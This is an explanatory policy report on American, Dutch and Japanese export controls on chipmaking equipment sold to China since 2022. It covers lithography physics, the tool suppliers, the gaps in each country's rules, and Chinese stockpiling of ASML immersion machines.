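# How long export controls on chipmaking equipment hold: China since 2022

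## How advanced chips are made and who makes the machines

Export controls on chipmaking tools are government restrictions on the sale of the machines that make computer chips, known in the trade as semiconductor manufacturing equipment. The United States has restricted sales of these machines to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan followed with their own rules. The Dutch government had already blocked exports of the most advanced kind of machine to China in 2019. The main aim is to limit the number and quality of artificial intelligence chips China can make.

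An advanced chip goes through hundreds of process steps on dozens of different machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. These machines account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new chip factory, or fab. Some sell for $5–10 million each, and the most expensive for nearly $400 million.

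### From bare wafer to finished chip

A fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds many copies of the same chip on it side by side. At the end it cuts the disc up, and each piece is a die. The circuit on a die consists of many patterned layers, one on top of another, and the fab makes each of them by sending the wafer round roughly the same loop. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 divides the loop into seven steps. (ASML, a Dutch company, is the largest maker of chipmaking tools.)

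The loop begins with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor over the wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, which changes when light hits it. In lithography, a machine sends light through or off a mask, a plate carrying the circuit pattern, and its optics shrink the image and focus it on the resist. The wafer shifts slightly and the machine prints the next patch. Baking and developing fix the pattern and wash part of the resist away, leaving a stencil. In etching, reactive gases eat into the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. On some layers the fab also fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. Finally, the fab strips off the remaining resist, and the wafer goes back for the next layer.

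Chipmakers clean and check wafers throughout production. Cleaning tools remove residue and stray particles, since a single particle can ruin a die, and polishing tools flatten the surface for the next layer. Inspection and measurement tools look for defects and check that the patterns are in the right place. Optical tools are fast enough to keep up with production and send corrections back to the lithography machine. Electron-beam tools are slower but can detect much smaller defects.

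Making a chip takes up to six months, according to ASML. That delay makes it harder for fabs to try out a new process, because engineers may not learn until the final electrical tests that an early step went wrong. One selling point of ASML's newest electron-beam inspection tool is that it can reveal such errors up to a month and a half earlier.

### What sets the size of the smallest line

The finest patterns on a chip are rows of parallel lines. The distance from the start of one line to the start of the next is the pitch, and half of it, the half-pitch, is roughly the width of one line. A formula known as the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest half-pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

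half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The remaining term, k1, covers everything else a fab can tune, such as the resist, the shape of the illumination and the corrections built into the mask. ASML's page *CD = k1 • λ / NA* gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k1, and a single exposure cannot go below it.

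Most layers of most chips come from deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and the best of these use light of 193 nm, a nanometre (nm) being a millionth of a millimetre. Numerical aperture equals the refractive index of whatever lies between lens and wafer, multiplied by the sine of the angle at the edge of the light cone. A sine cannot exceed 1 and the index of air is almost exactly 1, so a machine working in air cannot get past an aperture of 1. Water has a higher index. In 2003, as ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* recounts, the company developed machines that project the light through a layer of water, and the aperture rose to 1.35. This is immersion DUV. With a k1 of 0.28, a demanding value close to the floor, it reaches

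0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm.

Lowering k1 to 0.25 would only reduce the resolution limit to 36 nm. To print finer lines with the same machine, a fab has to use multipatterning methods, which build one layer from several coarser exposures or add extra deposition and etching steps.

The other way out is a shorter wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, and the standard model has an aperture of 0.33. At the same k1 the formula gives

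0.28 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 11.5 nm,

or lines about three and a half times finer. Fabs generally run EUV at a somewhat higher k1 than that, so the practical limit is a little coarser, but the gap to immersion DUV remains very large. One EUV exposure can replace several immersion exposures, with fewer masks and fewer chances of error.

The machine is very hard to build because it uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Almost every material absorbs this light, including air and glass, so it has to travel through a vacuum and the optics have to be mirrors. ASML's mirrors have more than 100 layers and are polished smooth to within less than the width of an atom. To produce the light, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin every second, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Each machine contains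 over 100,000 parts.

ASML rates its current standard EUV machine at 220 wafers an hour, fewer than the 275 to 330 that Fedasiuk and Torres give for a common class of immersion machine. A fab with enough immersion machines, enough money and a tolerance for waste may therefore be able to make advanced chips without EUV.

### Node names, yield and overlay

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing, or node, with a length, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. Decades ago the number matched a real dimension on the chip, but it no longer does. ASML designed its newest EUV platform, with an aperture of 0.55, for logic chips from the "2 nm" node onwards. Yet according to the formula, the finest half-pitch it can print in one exposure is about 6 nm, even at the lowest possible k1.

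Within one company, a smaller node number still means more transistors in the same area and usually less power for the same work. Comparisons between companies are rough because each picks its own labels. A node name also doesn't show which machines the fab used or how much money it lost using them. For example, SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), sold 7nm chips in 2022 even though it had no EUV machines.

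Yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, matters because a wafer costs the same to process however many of its dies work. If a wafer has room for 60 large dies, the fab has 48 to sell at a yield of 80% but only 12 at 20%, and each of those 12 has cost four times as much. Extra steps lower yield because the losses multiply. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7nm logic chip. If each step left 99.5% of the dies working (an invented figure, for illustration), 67% would still work after 80 steps and 55% after 120.

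Overlay is how accurately one printed pattern lines up with the one beneath it. A wire that misses its contact point by a few nanometres can ruin the chip, even if the wire itself is perfect. Multipatterning requires even more accurate overlay, because the separate exposures that make up a single layer must also line up with each other. Machines for advanced chips therefore need accurate overlay as well as fine resolution, although arguments about lithography machines focus mostly on resolution.

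### The suppliers

Seven companies from three countries matter most for the controls.

| Company | Home country | Main chipmaking tools |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography, including all EUV machines; some inspection and measurement |
| Nikon | Japan | Lithography, up to immersion DUV |
| Canon | Japan | Lithography for coarser layers |
| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition, etching, ion implantation, polishing |
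| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Resist coating and developing, etching, deposition, cleaning |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement |

The world spent $136.2 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, a market ranking that also covers equipment for testing finished chips. ASML ranked first with $27.5 billion, about a fifth of the total, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. The same five companies led the year before. TechInsights also reports that Chinese toolmakers benefited from the gaps foreign suppliers left in the Chinese market.

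A supplier's share of the whole equipment market is a poor guide to how replaceable it is. Morningstar's company profile, *Tokyo Electron Ltd*, puts Tokyo Electron's share of spending on wafer fabrication tools in 2025 at 10%. But Envalith, a Japanese investment research firm, reports that the company held 91% of the world market for the machines that coat wafers with resist and develop them, against 23% in dry etching. Every lithography machine needs a coater, and fabs have hardly any choice of coater, though they can choose among several good etching tools. Inspection also has a dominant supplier, KLA, according to Robert Castellano (2026) in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025*. He finds that KLA, Lam Research and ASML gained share in the markets they serve during 2025, while Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron lost some.

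Lithography is the extreme case, although counting machines makes the market look competitive. Nikon's *Financial Results for the year ended March 31, 2026* (2026) put the world market at about 570 lithography machines in 2025. ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new machines that year, just over half the total. Much of the rest is Canon's, and Canon's *First Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) projected sales of 238 chip lithography machines for 2026. However, all of Canon's machines use light of 248 nm or 365 nm. With a k1 of 0.28 and the largest aperture possible in air, the formula gives half-pitches no finer than about 69 nm and 102 nm, respectively. These machines can print the coarser layers of a chip but can't replace immersion machines.

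Nikon is ASML's only established rival in immersion DUV, and it now sells almost no immersion machines. Fedasiuk and Torres put ASML's share of shipments at 90%, but the two companies' sales figures suggest it has been higher recently. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024. Nikon sold three in the year to March 2025 and none the following year, and it forecasts three for the year to March 2027.

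Nikon (2026) told investors in May that several large chipmakers were making more specific inquiries about its current immersion model, and its chief executive has said that orders are close. Paul van Gerven (2026) points out in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* that a lower price may not be enough, because a fab that already owns ASML machines needs any new supplier's machine to align its patterns with the layers those machines printed. This alignment, called overlay, gives ASML an advantage even over a rival with equal specifications. Chinese lithography machines must meet the same requirement in fabs equipped with ASML machines.

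### Why controlling machines differs from controlling chips

After a ban on finished chips, a buyer can keep using the chips it has, but newer designs soon outclass them. A machine delivered the day before a ban can still be used to make new chips year after year. An immersion lithography machine running around the clock at 275 wafers an hour could theoretically make up to 2.4 million wafer exposures a year. Real output is lower because machines stop for repairs and wait for wafers.

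ASML says that about 95% of the lithography machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. It introduced its PAS 5500 model in the early 1990s and plans to keep it running until at least 2035. The machines a country buys before an export control takes effect may therefore shape its chip output for decades, and announcing the control in advance gives the country a reason to buy quickly.

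Because the machines last so long, their owners also depend on the maker for spare parts, software and trained engineers. Fedasiuk and Torres, who argue for tighter controls, say the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. According to ASML's accounts, servicing and upgrading machines already in customers' fabs brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. To keep the PAS 5500 running, even ASML, which designed it, has had to redesign obsolete electronics, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer some of its own parts. An owner cut off from the maker would face that work with less knowledge, though ASML's experience also shows that determined engineers can keep an old machine going after the original parts run out.

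### What "durability" means

The question of how long a control holds has three answers, and they can differ a great deal for the same machine.

A tool counts as unavailable from the date a government blocks it until Chinese fabs can get it again, whether through a rule change, a seller outside the rules or smuggling. For EUV machines, this period starts in 2019. The start is harder to date for many other tools, because the rules cover only certain models, buyers or factories.

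The effect of denying a fab a tool depends partly on how much worse the substitute is. Using another tool can raise the fab's costs, lower its yield, slow its output or make its chips worse. If the substitute is nearly as good, the denial may achieve little even if it lasts ten years. The effect also depends on the company, because one with state backing and a customer that has nowhere else to go may tolerate costs that would ruin a commercial foundry.

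A domestic replacement works in volume production when it runs day after day in a fab that makes chips for sale, at a speed and yield the fab finds acceptable. A laboratory prototype or a single machine on trial does not meet that standard. Even ASML, the market leader, needs years to get from a first machine to routine use. It introduced its standard EUV platform in 2013 and shipped the first system meant for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. Customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on its newer, higher-aperture EUV machines by the end of 2025, but ASML still did not expect those machines to begin supporting volume production until 2027.

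IAPS estimates that commercialising EUV took ASML €6 billion and 17 years of research and development. Those figures are a poor forecast for China, which could need more time and money or less. As a latecomer, China knows that the design works, can study published research and can hire people who have done it before. But ASML could buy from the best suppliers anywhere (it now has about 5,100) and had the world's leading chipmakers to test its machines, whereas China also has to replace many of those suppliers.

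## The American, Dutch and Japanese rules and the gaps between them

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan each license exports of chipmaking tools under their own laws and their own lists of machines. The lists overlap but are not identical, and the three countries have never published a joint rule. Whether a Chinese fab can get a particular machine depends on the model, who owns the fab, what the fab makes and where the machine ships from.

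### How the American rules apply to one sale

Suppose an American company wants to sell an etching tool to a fab in Shanghai. The tool is "node-agnostic", meaning a fab can use it to make either 7nm or 28nm chips.

The company first checks the Commerce Control List, the US government's catalogue of sensitive goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, requires a licence for certain tools on the list, whoever the Chinese buyer is. This countrywide control covers more than three dozen tools that only advanced production needs, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The etcher in this example is not one of them.

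Next the company has to consider what the fab makes. Under the end-use rule, a tool that is otherwise free to ship needs a licence if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the fab will use it for advanced chips. "Advanced" means 16/14 nm or below for processors and 128 layers or more for flash memory. DRAM, the main working memory of computers, has its own thresholds. If the Shanghai fab makes only 28 nm chips, the company can ship the tool.

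The answer changes if the buyer is on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. SMIC has been on it since December 2020, so the company would need a licence to sell SMIC the etcher even for a 28nm line.

If the company builds the same etcher in Malaysia, it still needs a US licence to ship it to any of 16 Chinese buyers on the Entity List. Goods made abroad normally fall outside US export law unless they contain enough controlled American content, but the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools. For these 16 buyers, the Bureau of Industry and Security applies a very wide version of the rule, which covers any foreign-made tool containing even one chip from a factory that uses American equipment. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements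 to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the bureau presumes that every chip comes from such a factory. A Japanese company could ship a similar etcher from Japan to the same buyers without a US licence, because the bureau exempts Japan, the Netherlands and 31 other countries.

An exporter that needs a licence may still get one. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they decide each application without that presumption. When the bureau listed SMIC in 2020, it presumed denial only for items uniquely required to make chips of 10 nm and below, and reviewed everything else case by case. The House Select Committee calls this policy permissive and found that the bureau later licensed sales to SMIC.

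Under a separate rule, American citizens, residents and companies need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, so an American engineer can't install or repair even a non-American tool at an advanced Chinese fab without one.

### The EUV refusal and the American rule of October 2022

The Dutch government kept EUV machines out of China without writing a new rule. EUV was already on the EU's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, which need a licence to export. In 2019 the government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship a machine to a Chinese customer, and it has not approved one since. Because the restriction began as a licensing decision, the Dutch government gazette has no notice marking its start. In a 2023 statement on the next round of Dutch controls, reposted by TechPowerUp, ASML mentioned the EUV restriction only as a reminder.

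The American rule of 7 October 2022 covered much more of the production process. Its restrictions on tools took effect that day, those on American engineers and companies on 12 October, and most of those on advanced chips and supercomputers on 21 October. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), appeared in the Federal Register on 13 October.

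For toolmakers, the rule mainly added specified deposition tools to the countrywide list and created the end-use rule, which covers everything under US jurisdiction that goes to an advanced Chinese fab. The rule set no new limit on ASML's immersion machines. Foreign suppliers could keep selling from outside the United States if their tools contained little enough American content and they kept American staff away from the work, so for the first nine months the new restrictions fell mainly on Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

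### Japan and the Netherlands in 2023

In late January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington that Japan and the Netherlands would add their own controls. They published no text, so the rules that followed are the best public evidence of what they agreed. In March the Dutch government told parliament that it had held talks with international partners and would control a few very specific technologies, including deposition tools and the most advanced immersion DUV machines.

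Japan's rule took effect first, on 23 July 2023. It requires licences for 23 categories of tool: 11 in deposition, four in lithography, three in etching, three in cleaning, one in heat treatment and one in inspection. The Japanese government did not name China as the target, but China is not among the 42 friendly countries and regions for which exporters can use a simpler bulk licence.

Accounts of the Dutch rule give different dates because the minister signed it on 23 June 2023, the Staatscourant (the Dutch gazette) published it on 30 June and it took effect on 1 September. The rule, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), sets two technical tests for lithography machines that use light of 193 nm or longer, rather than naming ASML models.

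The first test is a resolution of 45 nm or finer, which the order calculates from the Rayleigh criterion with k1 fixed at 0.25. At 193 nm, a machine needs a numerical aperture of at least

0.25 × 193 nm / 45 nm ≈ 1.07

to meet it, and only immersion machines have one that large. The second test is an overlay of 1.50 nm or less when the same machine prints both layers. ASML's statement named the models that would need licences: the NXT:2000i and every later immersion machine.

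The order also covers the thin membranes that protect EUV masks from dust, the machines that make those membranes, three kinds of deposition equipment, and related software and know-how. It applies to specially designed parts as well as complete tools. Exporters need a licence for any destination outside the EU. The Dutch government called the step "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The ministry expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that.

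### The older immersion machines

The 1.50 nm threshold left out two older ASML models that Chinese fabs also wanted, the NXT:1970i and the NXT:1980i. The US government covered them in a rule issued in October 2023, which took effect on 17 November. The rule required a US licence for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm if they contained any American parts and were going to a Chinese fab that made advanced logic chips. The requirement did not apply if the exporting country had its own controls on the machine. The rule also added more tools to the countrywide list and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, extended the list's licence requirements beyond mainland China to Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

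For almost a year, the US government therefore decided on exports of some Dutch machines that the Dutch government did not control. The Dutch government took over those decisions on 7 September 2024. Its amendment, the Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), is dated 2 September and was published on 6 September. It uses the same overlay range as the American rule, 1.50 to 2.40 nm. Exporters had one day's notice, compared with two months in 2023.

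| Lithography machine | ASML models | Dutch export licence | Which list |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | NXE and EXE series | Already required; refused for China since 2019 | EU-wide |
| Immersion DUV, overlay 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and later | From 1 September 2023 | EU-wide since 15 November 2025 |
| Immersion DUV, overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | From 7 September 2024 | Dutch only |
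| Dry DUV | NXT:1470 and others | Not required | None |

The Dutch licensing requirement formally applies to every buyer outside the EU, but it seems to have worked more like a restriction on named buyers. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the Dutch government stressed that the measure was not an export ban and that it would judge applications case by case. A year later, the House Select Committee still described older immersion machines as off limits only to particular Chinese companies.

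### The rules of December 2024

By late 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign-made tools that depended on American technology. On 2 December it issued its largest revision of the controls since 2022, though sellers had until 31 December to comply with most of it. The revision controlled 24 more types of tool and three types of software, and added 140 entries to the Entity List, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024).

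The revision also created two new foreign direct product rules. One applies countrywide and covers the most sensitive foreign-made tools. The other covers a much longer list of tools and parts, but only for the 16 buyers in the etcher example, which the bureau marks with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List.

Some of the changes closed gaps that Chinese companies had found. The 2022 rule counted DRAM as advanced if its half-pitch was 18 nm or less. The memory maker CXMT reportedly recalculated its chips' features so that they fell outside the controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The new definition uses the area of a memory cell and the density of the finished memory, so a company can no longer avoid it by packing cells more tightly, or stacking them, at the same half-pitch.

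The bureau also made one exception, under which a fab on the Entity List that doesn't make advanced chips can still receive older kinds of tool if its entry allows it. The supplier has to notify the bureau 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the fab isn't using the tool for advanced chips. Only one company qualified when the rule came out.

### Additions and suspensions since 2025

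The Dutch government extended its list again on 1 April 2025, after publishing the change in January. The Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) adds cleaning tools, several kinds of deposition tool and inspection machines that find defects of 21 nm or smaller. It also covers systems that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, and software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks. Under another entry, exporters need a licence for any equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion machine by 1% or more.

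Part of the Dutch list became European law in November 2025. The EU-wide list has included immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less since 15 November, according to the Staatscourant's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025). The older models remain only on the Dutch list, which applies to exports from the Netherlands, so it would not by itself stop a company in another EU country from selling a used NXT:1980i to China.

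The US government tightened some rules over the same period and loosened others. The bureau added 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List in March 2025 and 23 more in September. It also ended a standing exemption for the Chinese fabs of two South Korean memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, effective 31 December 2025. But in July it dropped a new licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. The Congressional Research Service also cites reports that the bureau held back other measures against China during tariff talks.

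The biggest American change of 2025, the Affiliates Rule, was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it at the end of September, extending the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by a listed organisation. On 10 November the bureau suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal. In return, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) later moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. China extended its suspension of controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

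### Sister companies and neighbouring buildings

The Entity List restricts companies by name, and new companies are easy to set up in China. The House Select Committee gives an example from Shenzhen, where one state investment company owns several chip businesses. The US government listed one of them, Pengxinwei, in December 2022. Pengxinwei runs a fab that the committee links to Huawei. Another, Pengxinxu, which the committee also links to Huawei, stayed off the list until December 2024. In the meantime, Pengxinxu became one of the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five biggest toolmakers.

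The committee suspects that some suppliers adjusted to this. It found that Lam Research may have moved some sales in 2023 and 2024 from listed companies to newer, unlisted ones. It did not accuse Lam or any other toolmaker of breaking the law, which at the time allowed sales to unlisted companies that were not making advanced chips.

Even if the Affiliates Rule comes back, it won't fully solve this problem, because it only extends restrictions from a listed parent to its subsidiaries. Pengxinwei and Pengxinxu are sister companies, so listing the first would not have restricted the second. The committee adds that Chinese companies can cooperate without any formal corporate ties.

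Another weakness was that CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, was not on the Entity List when the committee reported in October 2025. The end-use rule still restricted tools for its advanced production, but suppliers could sell it other tools if they had no reason to think the tools were for advanced chips. If CXMT had been listed, suppliers would not have had to judge what the tools were for.

The end-use rule also depends on what counts as one factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats each building as a separate facility, so a company could in principle make advanced chips in one building and order unrestricted tools for the one next door. Since December 2024, sellers have had to treat physically connected buildings as a single facility if chips in production can pass between them, unless they can show that the destination building isn't making advanced chips. Unconnected buildings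 still count as separate facilities.

There is also little to stop a tool from being moved after delivery. A change of user or purpose within China needs a licence if the original export would have needed one for that user or purpose, but this can be enforced only if someone notices the change. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security has had trouble inspecting buyers in China, and that the "knowledge" standard limits how far a seller is liable for what happens to its goods.

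### Three lists and an exemption

The three countries' lists are fairly similar for the most advanced tools, but their rules differ much more for everything else an advanced fab buys. An American company needs a licence to sell SMIC almost anything. According to the House Select Committee, neither the Netherlands nor Japan has comparable restrictions on all tools and services for such buyers, although both restrict some specified tools by end user. A Chinese fab that can't get an American etcher may therefore be able to buy a Japanese one.

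The US government could close much of this gap on its own. As the committee points out, all modern chipmaking tools contain chips made with American technology, so the foreign direct product rule could apply to any of them. But the bureau chose to exempt 33 countries. It reasoned that their governments belong to international export control groups and have their own legal power to control the important tools. Those governments are not obliged, however, to use that power as Washington would.

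The exemption also softens American policy towards other suppliers. If a company wants to ship a tool from Malaysia to one of the 16 Footnote 5 buyers and an unrestricted foreign tool does the same job, the bureau by default reviews the application case by case. This makes some sense, since refusing the sale would only send the buyer to a competitor. It also means a gap in Japanese or Dutch controls can lead to a gap in American ones.

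### Complete tools and their parts

China's own toolmakers buy many of their parts abroad. Since 2022, the American end-use rule has required suppliers to get a licence before sending a Chinese toolmaker anything on the Commerce Control List that will go into specified kinds of chipmaking equipment. Suppliers can still send unlisted parts to a toolmaker that is not on the Entity List. Other governments decide whether to restrict parts outside US jurisdiction.

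The Dutch list includes parts specially designed for the machines it controls. A module that fits only an NXT:2000i needs a licence, but a standard motor or valve that a Chinese company builds into its own machine may not. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2025 that advanced Chinese fabs still had access to parts and servicing from allied countries (*Protecting the Foundation*).

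The US was also slow to deal with Chinese toolmakers. Until December 2024 AMEC, one of the largest, belonged to a US programme for trusted buyers, whose members can receive certain controlled goods without individual licences. So for more than two years, while US policy was to hold back Chinese toolmaking, AMEC had easier access to American goods than an ordinary customer. The House Select Committee wants new restrictions on parts. It also wants officials to ask the industry regularly which parts are critical, which suggests that the government hasn't yet settled the question.

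### The case for narrow rules and for broad ones

All three governments began with narrow rules, partly because the same tools make the chips in cars and household appliances. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it calibrated its controls to affect advanced production "without significantly impacting global commercial supply chains". The Dutch trade minister gave much the same reason in 2023 for drafting the order as precisely as possible. Narrow rules are also easier for allies to accept. The Dutch orders are based on public security, and in the explanatory notes the government calls the licence requirement proportionate and says it affects a small part of the companies' product range. A ban on every tool that can process a modern wafer would be much harder to defend on those grounds.

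Another common argument against broad controls is that they would push China to build its own tools. The House Select Committee replies that China was already trying, citing a 2015 government roadmap that set targets for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. This reply is convincing about the government's intentions but less so about the fabs. A fab manager who can still order from Tokyo Electron has little reason to risk a production line on an untested Chinese tool, whatever Beijing wants. A countrywide ban would remove that choice and give Chinese toolmakers customers they might otherwise wait years for.

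McGuire and the committee want countrywide controls on far more equipment, including the older immersion machines. Their best evidence is the record of the Entity List. Companies now under US restrictions provided 45% of the revenue from China of four of the five big toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, though some of those buyers were not restricted until the end of that period. A countrywide rule would apply to every buyer in China. It would also be simpler, and the bureau concedes that calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

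The committee also thinks toolmakers could afford to lose the sales. It quotes ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, who said that if China were shut out, other countries would build the fabs instead after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". But he was talking about demand by 2030, and the adjustment could still be painful for companies that got 39% of their revenue from China in 2024.

Broad controls would achieve much less if only American companies had to follow them. McGuire proposes suspending the allied exemptions until the Netherlands and Japan match the American rules. It is uncertain whether they would give in. The Dutch trade minister has already said that the MATCH Act, a pending US bill to restrict ASML's sales, goes "far, far too far", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026).

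## Buying ahead of the rules: China's stock of foreign machines

Chinese fabs responded to the controls by buying more foreign tools than ever, mostly kinds that the rules still allowed. They spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, which got the figures from the companies. That was 66% more than in 2022, which implies about $23 billion that year. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the 2024 spending. The totals include sales to foreign-owned fabs in China and are approximate because the toolmakers' financial years end in different months.

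American customs data miss much of this trade. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares sales to China by Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA with American exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016 and 3.1 times exports in 2024. The ratio rose because the companies increasingly shipped from factories in other countries, such as Singapore and Malaysia. A fall in American exports is therefore poor evidence that Chinese fabs are buying less.

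### Ordering before the deadline

The October 2022 rule gave buyers of American tools no official notice, and later rules gave them between one day and about three months. A fab that waited for the official text before ordering would rarely have received a lithography machine before the rule took effect, because toolmakers were still filling orders from 2021 and 2022.

Political developments gave Chinese fabs better warning. News of the Washington understanding came seven months before the first Dutch rule took effect, and the US government has said since 2022 that it would update its controls every year. Some companies had started preparing much earlier. CSIS cites a report that YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, began a campaign in 2019 to replace American suppliers. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it, although no significant US control applied to the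 company at the time.

Chinese fabs rushed to buy before the Dutch rule took effect in the third quarter of 2023. ASML's quarterly results show that China's share of its machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter to 24% in the second and 46% in the third. Chinese fabs kept buying ASML's best immersion machines, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i, until the Dutch restrictions stopped them. Fudzilla reports that China's newest production lines run on the 2050i and 2100i. It says those two models lost their export licences in September 2024, but the House Select Committee puts the restriction in late 2023 and found that Chinese orders for both fell to zero in 2024. The earlier date is more likely.

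Chinese fabs then turned to the older NXT:1980i, and their orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The US government extended its controls to this machine in October 2023, but required licences only for advanced fabs, so other fabs could keep ordering it. Pan and Cao reported in *How the latest US chip export controls exposed China’s weak link* that some analysts at the time thought strict enforcement could even slow China's expansion at mature nodes.

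The American Enterprise Institute describes a two-year window for stockpiling that lasted until September 2024. The actual window was shorter for the newest immersion machines and longer for the older ones, which most Chinese buyers could still get after the Dutch government began requiring export licenses for them.

### ASML's China sales from 2022 to 2026

ASML reports China's share both of its total sales, including servicing and upgrades, and of its machine sales alone. Newspapers often mix the two figures, which makes some swings in China's share look bigger than they were.

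| Period | ASML's sales to China | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% of all sales |
| 2023 | €7.2 billion | 26% of all sales |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% of all sales, 41% of machine sales |
| 2025 | about €8 billion, machines only | 33% of machine sales |
| First half of 2026 | about €2 billion, machines only | about 16% of machine sales |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about €1.9 billion, machines only | 23% of machine sales |
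| 2026, forecast | about €9 billion | about 20% of all sales |

The 2022 figures come from ASML's annual report, and Fudzilla relays those for 2023 and 2024. The machine-only shares for 2024 and 2025 come from HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026), a Hungarian news item. The euro amounts from 2025 onwards are estimates, calculated by multiplying ASML's worldwide sales by China's share.

ASML has repeatedly expected the boom to end sooner than it did. Its chief executive predicted that China would provide "a bit over 25%" of machine sales in 2025, and the result was 33%. In October 2025, the company warned again of a significant decline, this time in 2026 (Free Malaysia Today, *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026*, 2025). ASML had just reported a Chinese share of 42% for the third quarter, up from 27% in the second (Taipei Times, 2025). It had been 47% a year earlier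 (ICTbusiness, *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*, 2025).

The first half of 2026 seemed to confirm the warning. But in the third quarter, ASML's machine sales to China rose 109% from the quarter before, and China's share of its machine sales rose from 14% to 23%, according to 蕃新聞's *ASML對陸設備銷售暴增109％ 美國加碼出口管制難阻中國半導體擴產* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. ASML's worldwide sales that quarter were €11.66 billion, including €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrades, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026). The rest was machine sales, and China's 23% of that comes to about €1.9 billion.

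ASML now expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). With total sales of €44–45 billion, that is about €9 billion from China, only about an eighth below the 2024 record. China's share has fallen much further than its spending because ASML is selling much more elsewhere, especially EUV machines. ASML also expects Chinese demand to stay strong in 2027.

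### How many machines China has

ASML sold 81 immersion machines worldwide in 2022, 125 in 2023 and 129 in 2024. The House Select Committee puts China's share at 26%, 45% and 70%, or about 21, 56 and 90 machines, for a total of about 167. If ASML sold a similar number worldwide in 2025 and China's share of units fell in line with its share of revenue, Chinese fabs have received around 240 immersion machines since the start of 2022.

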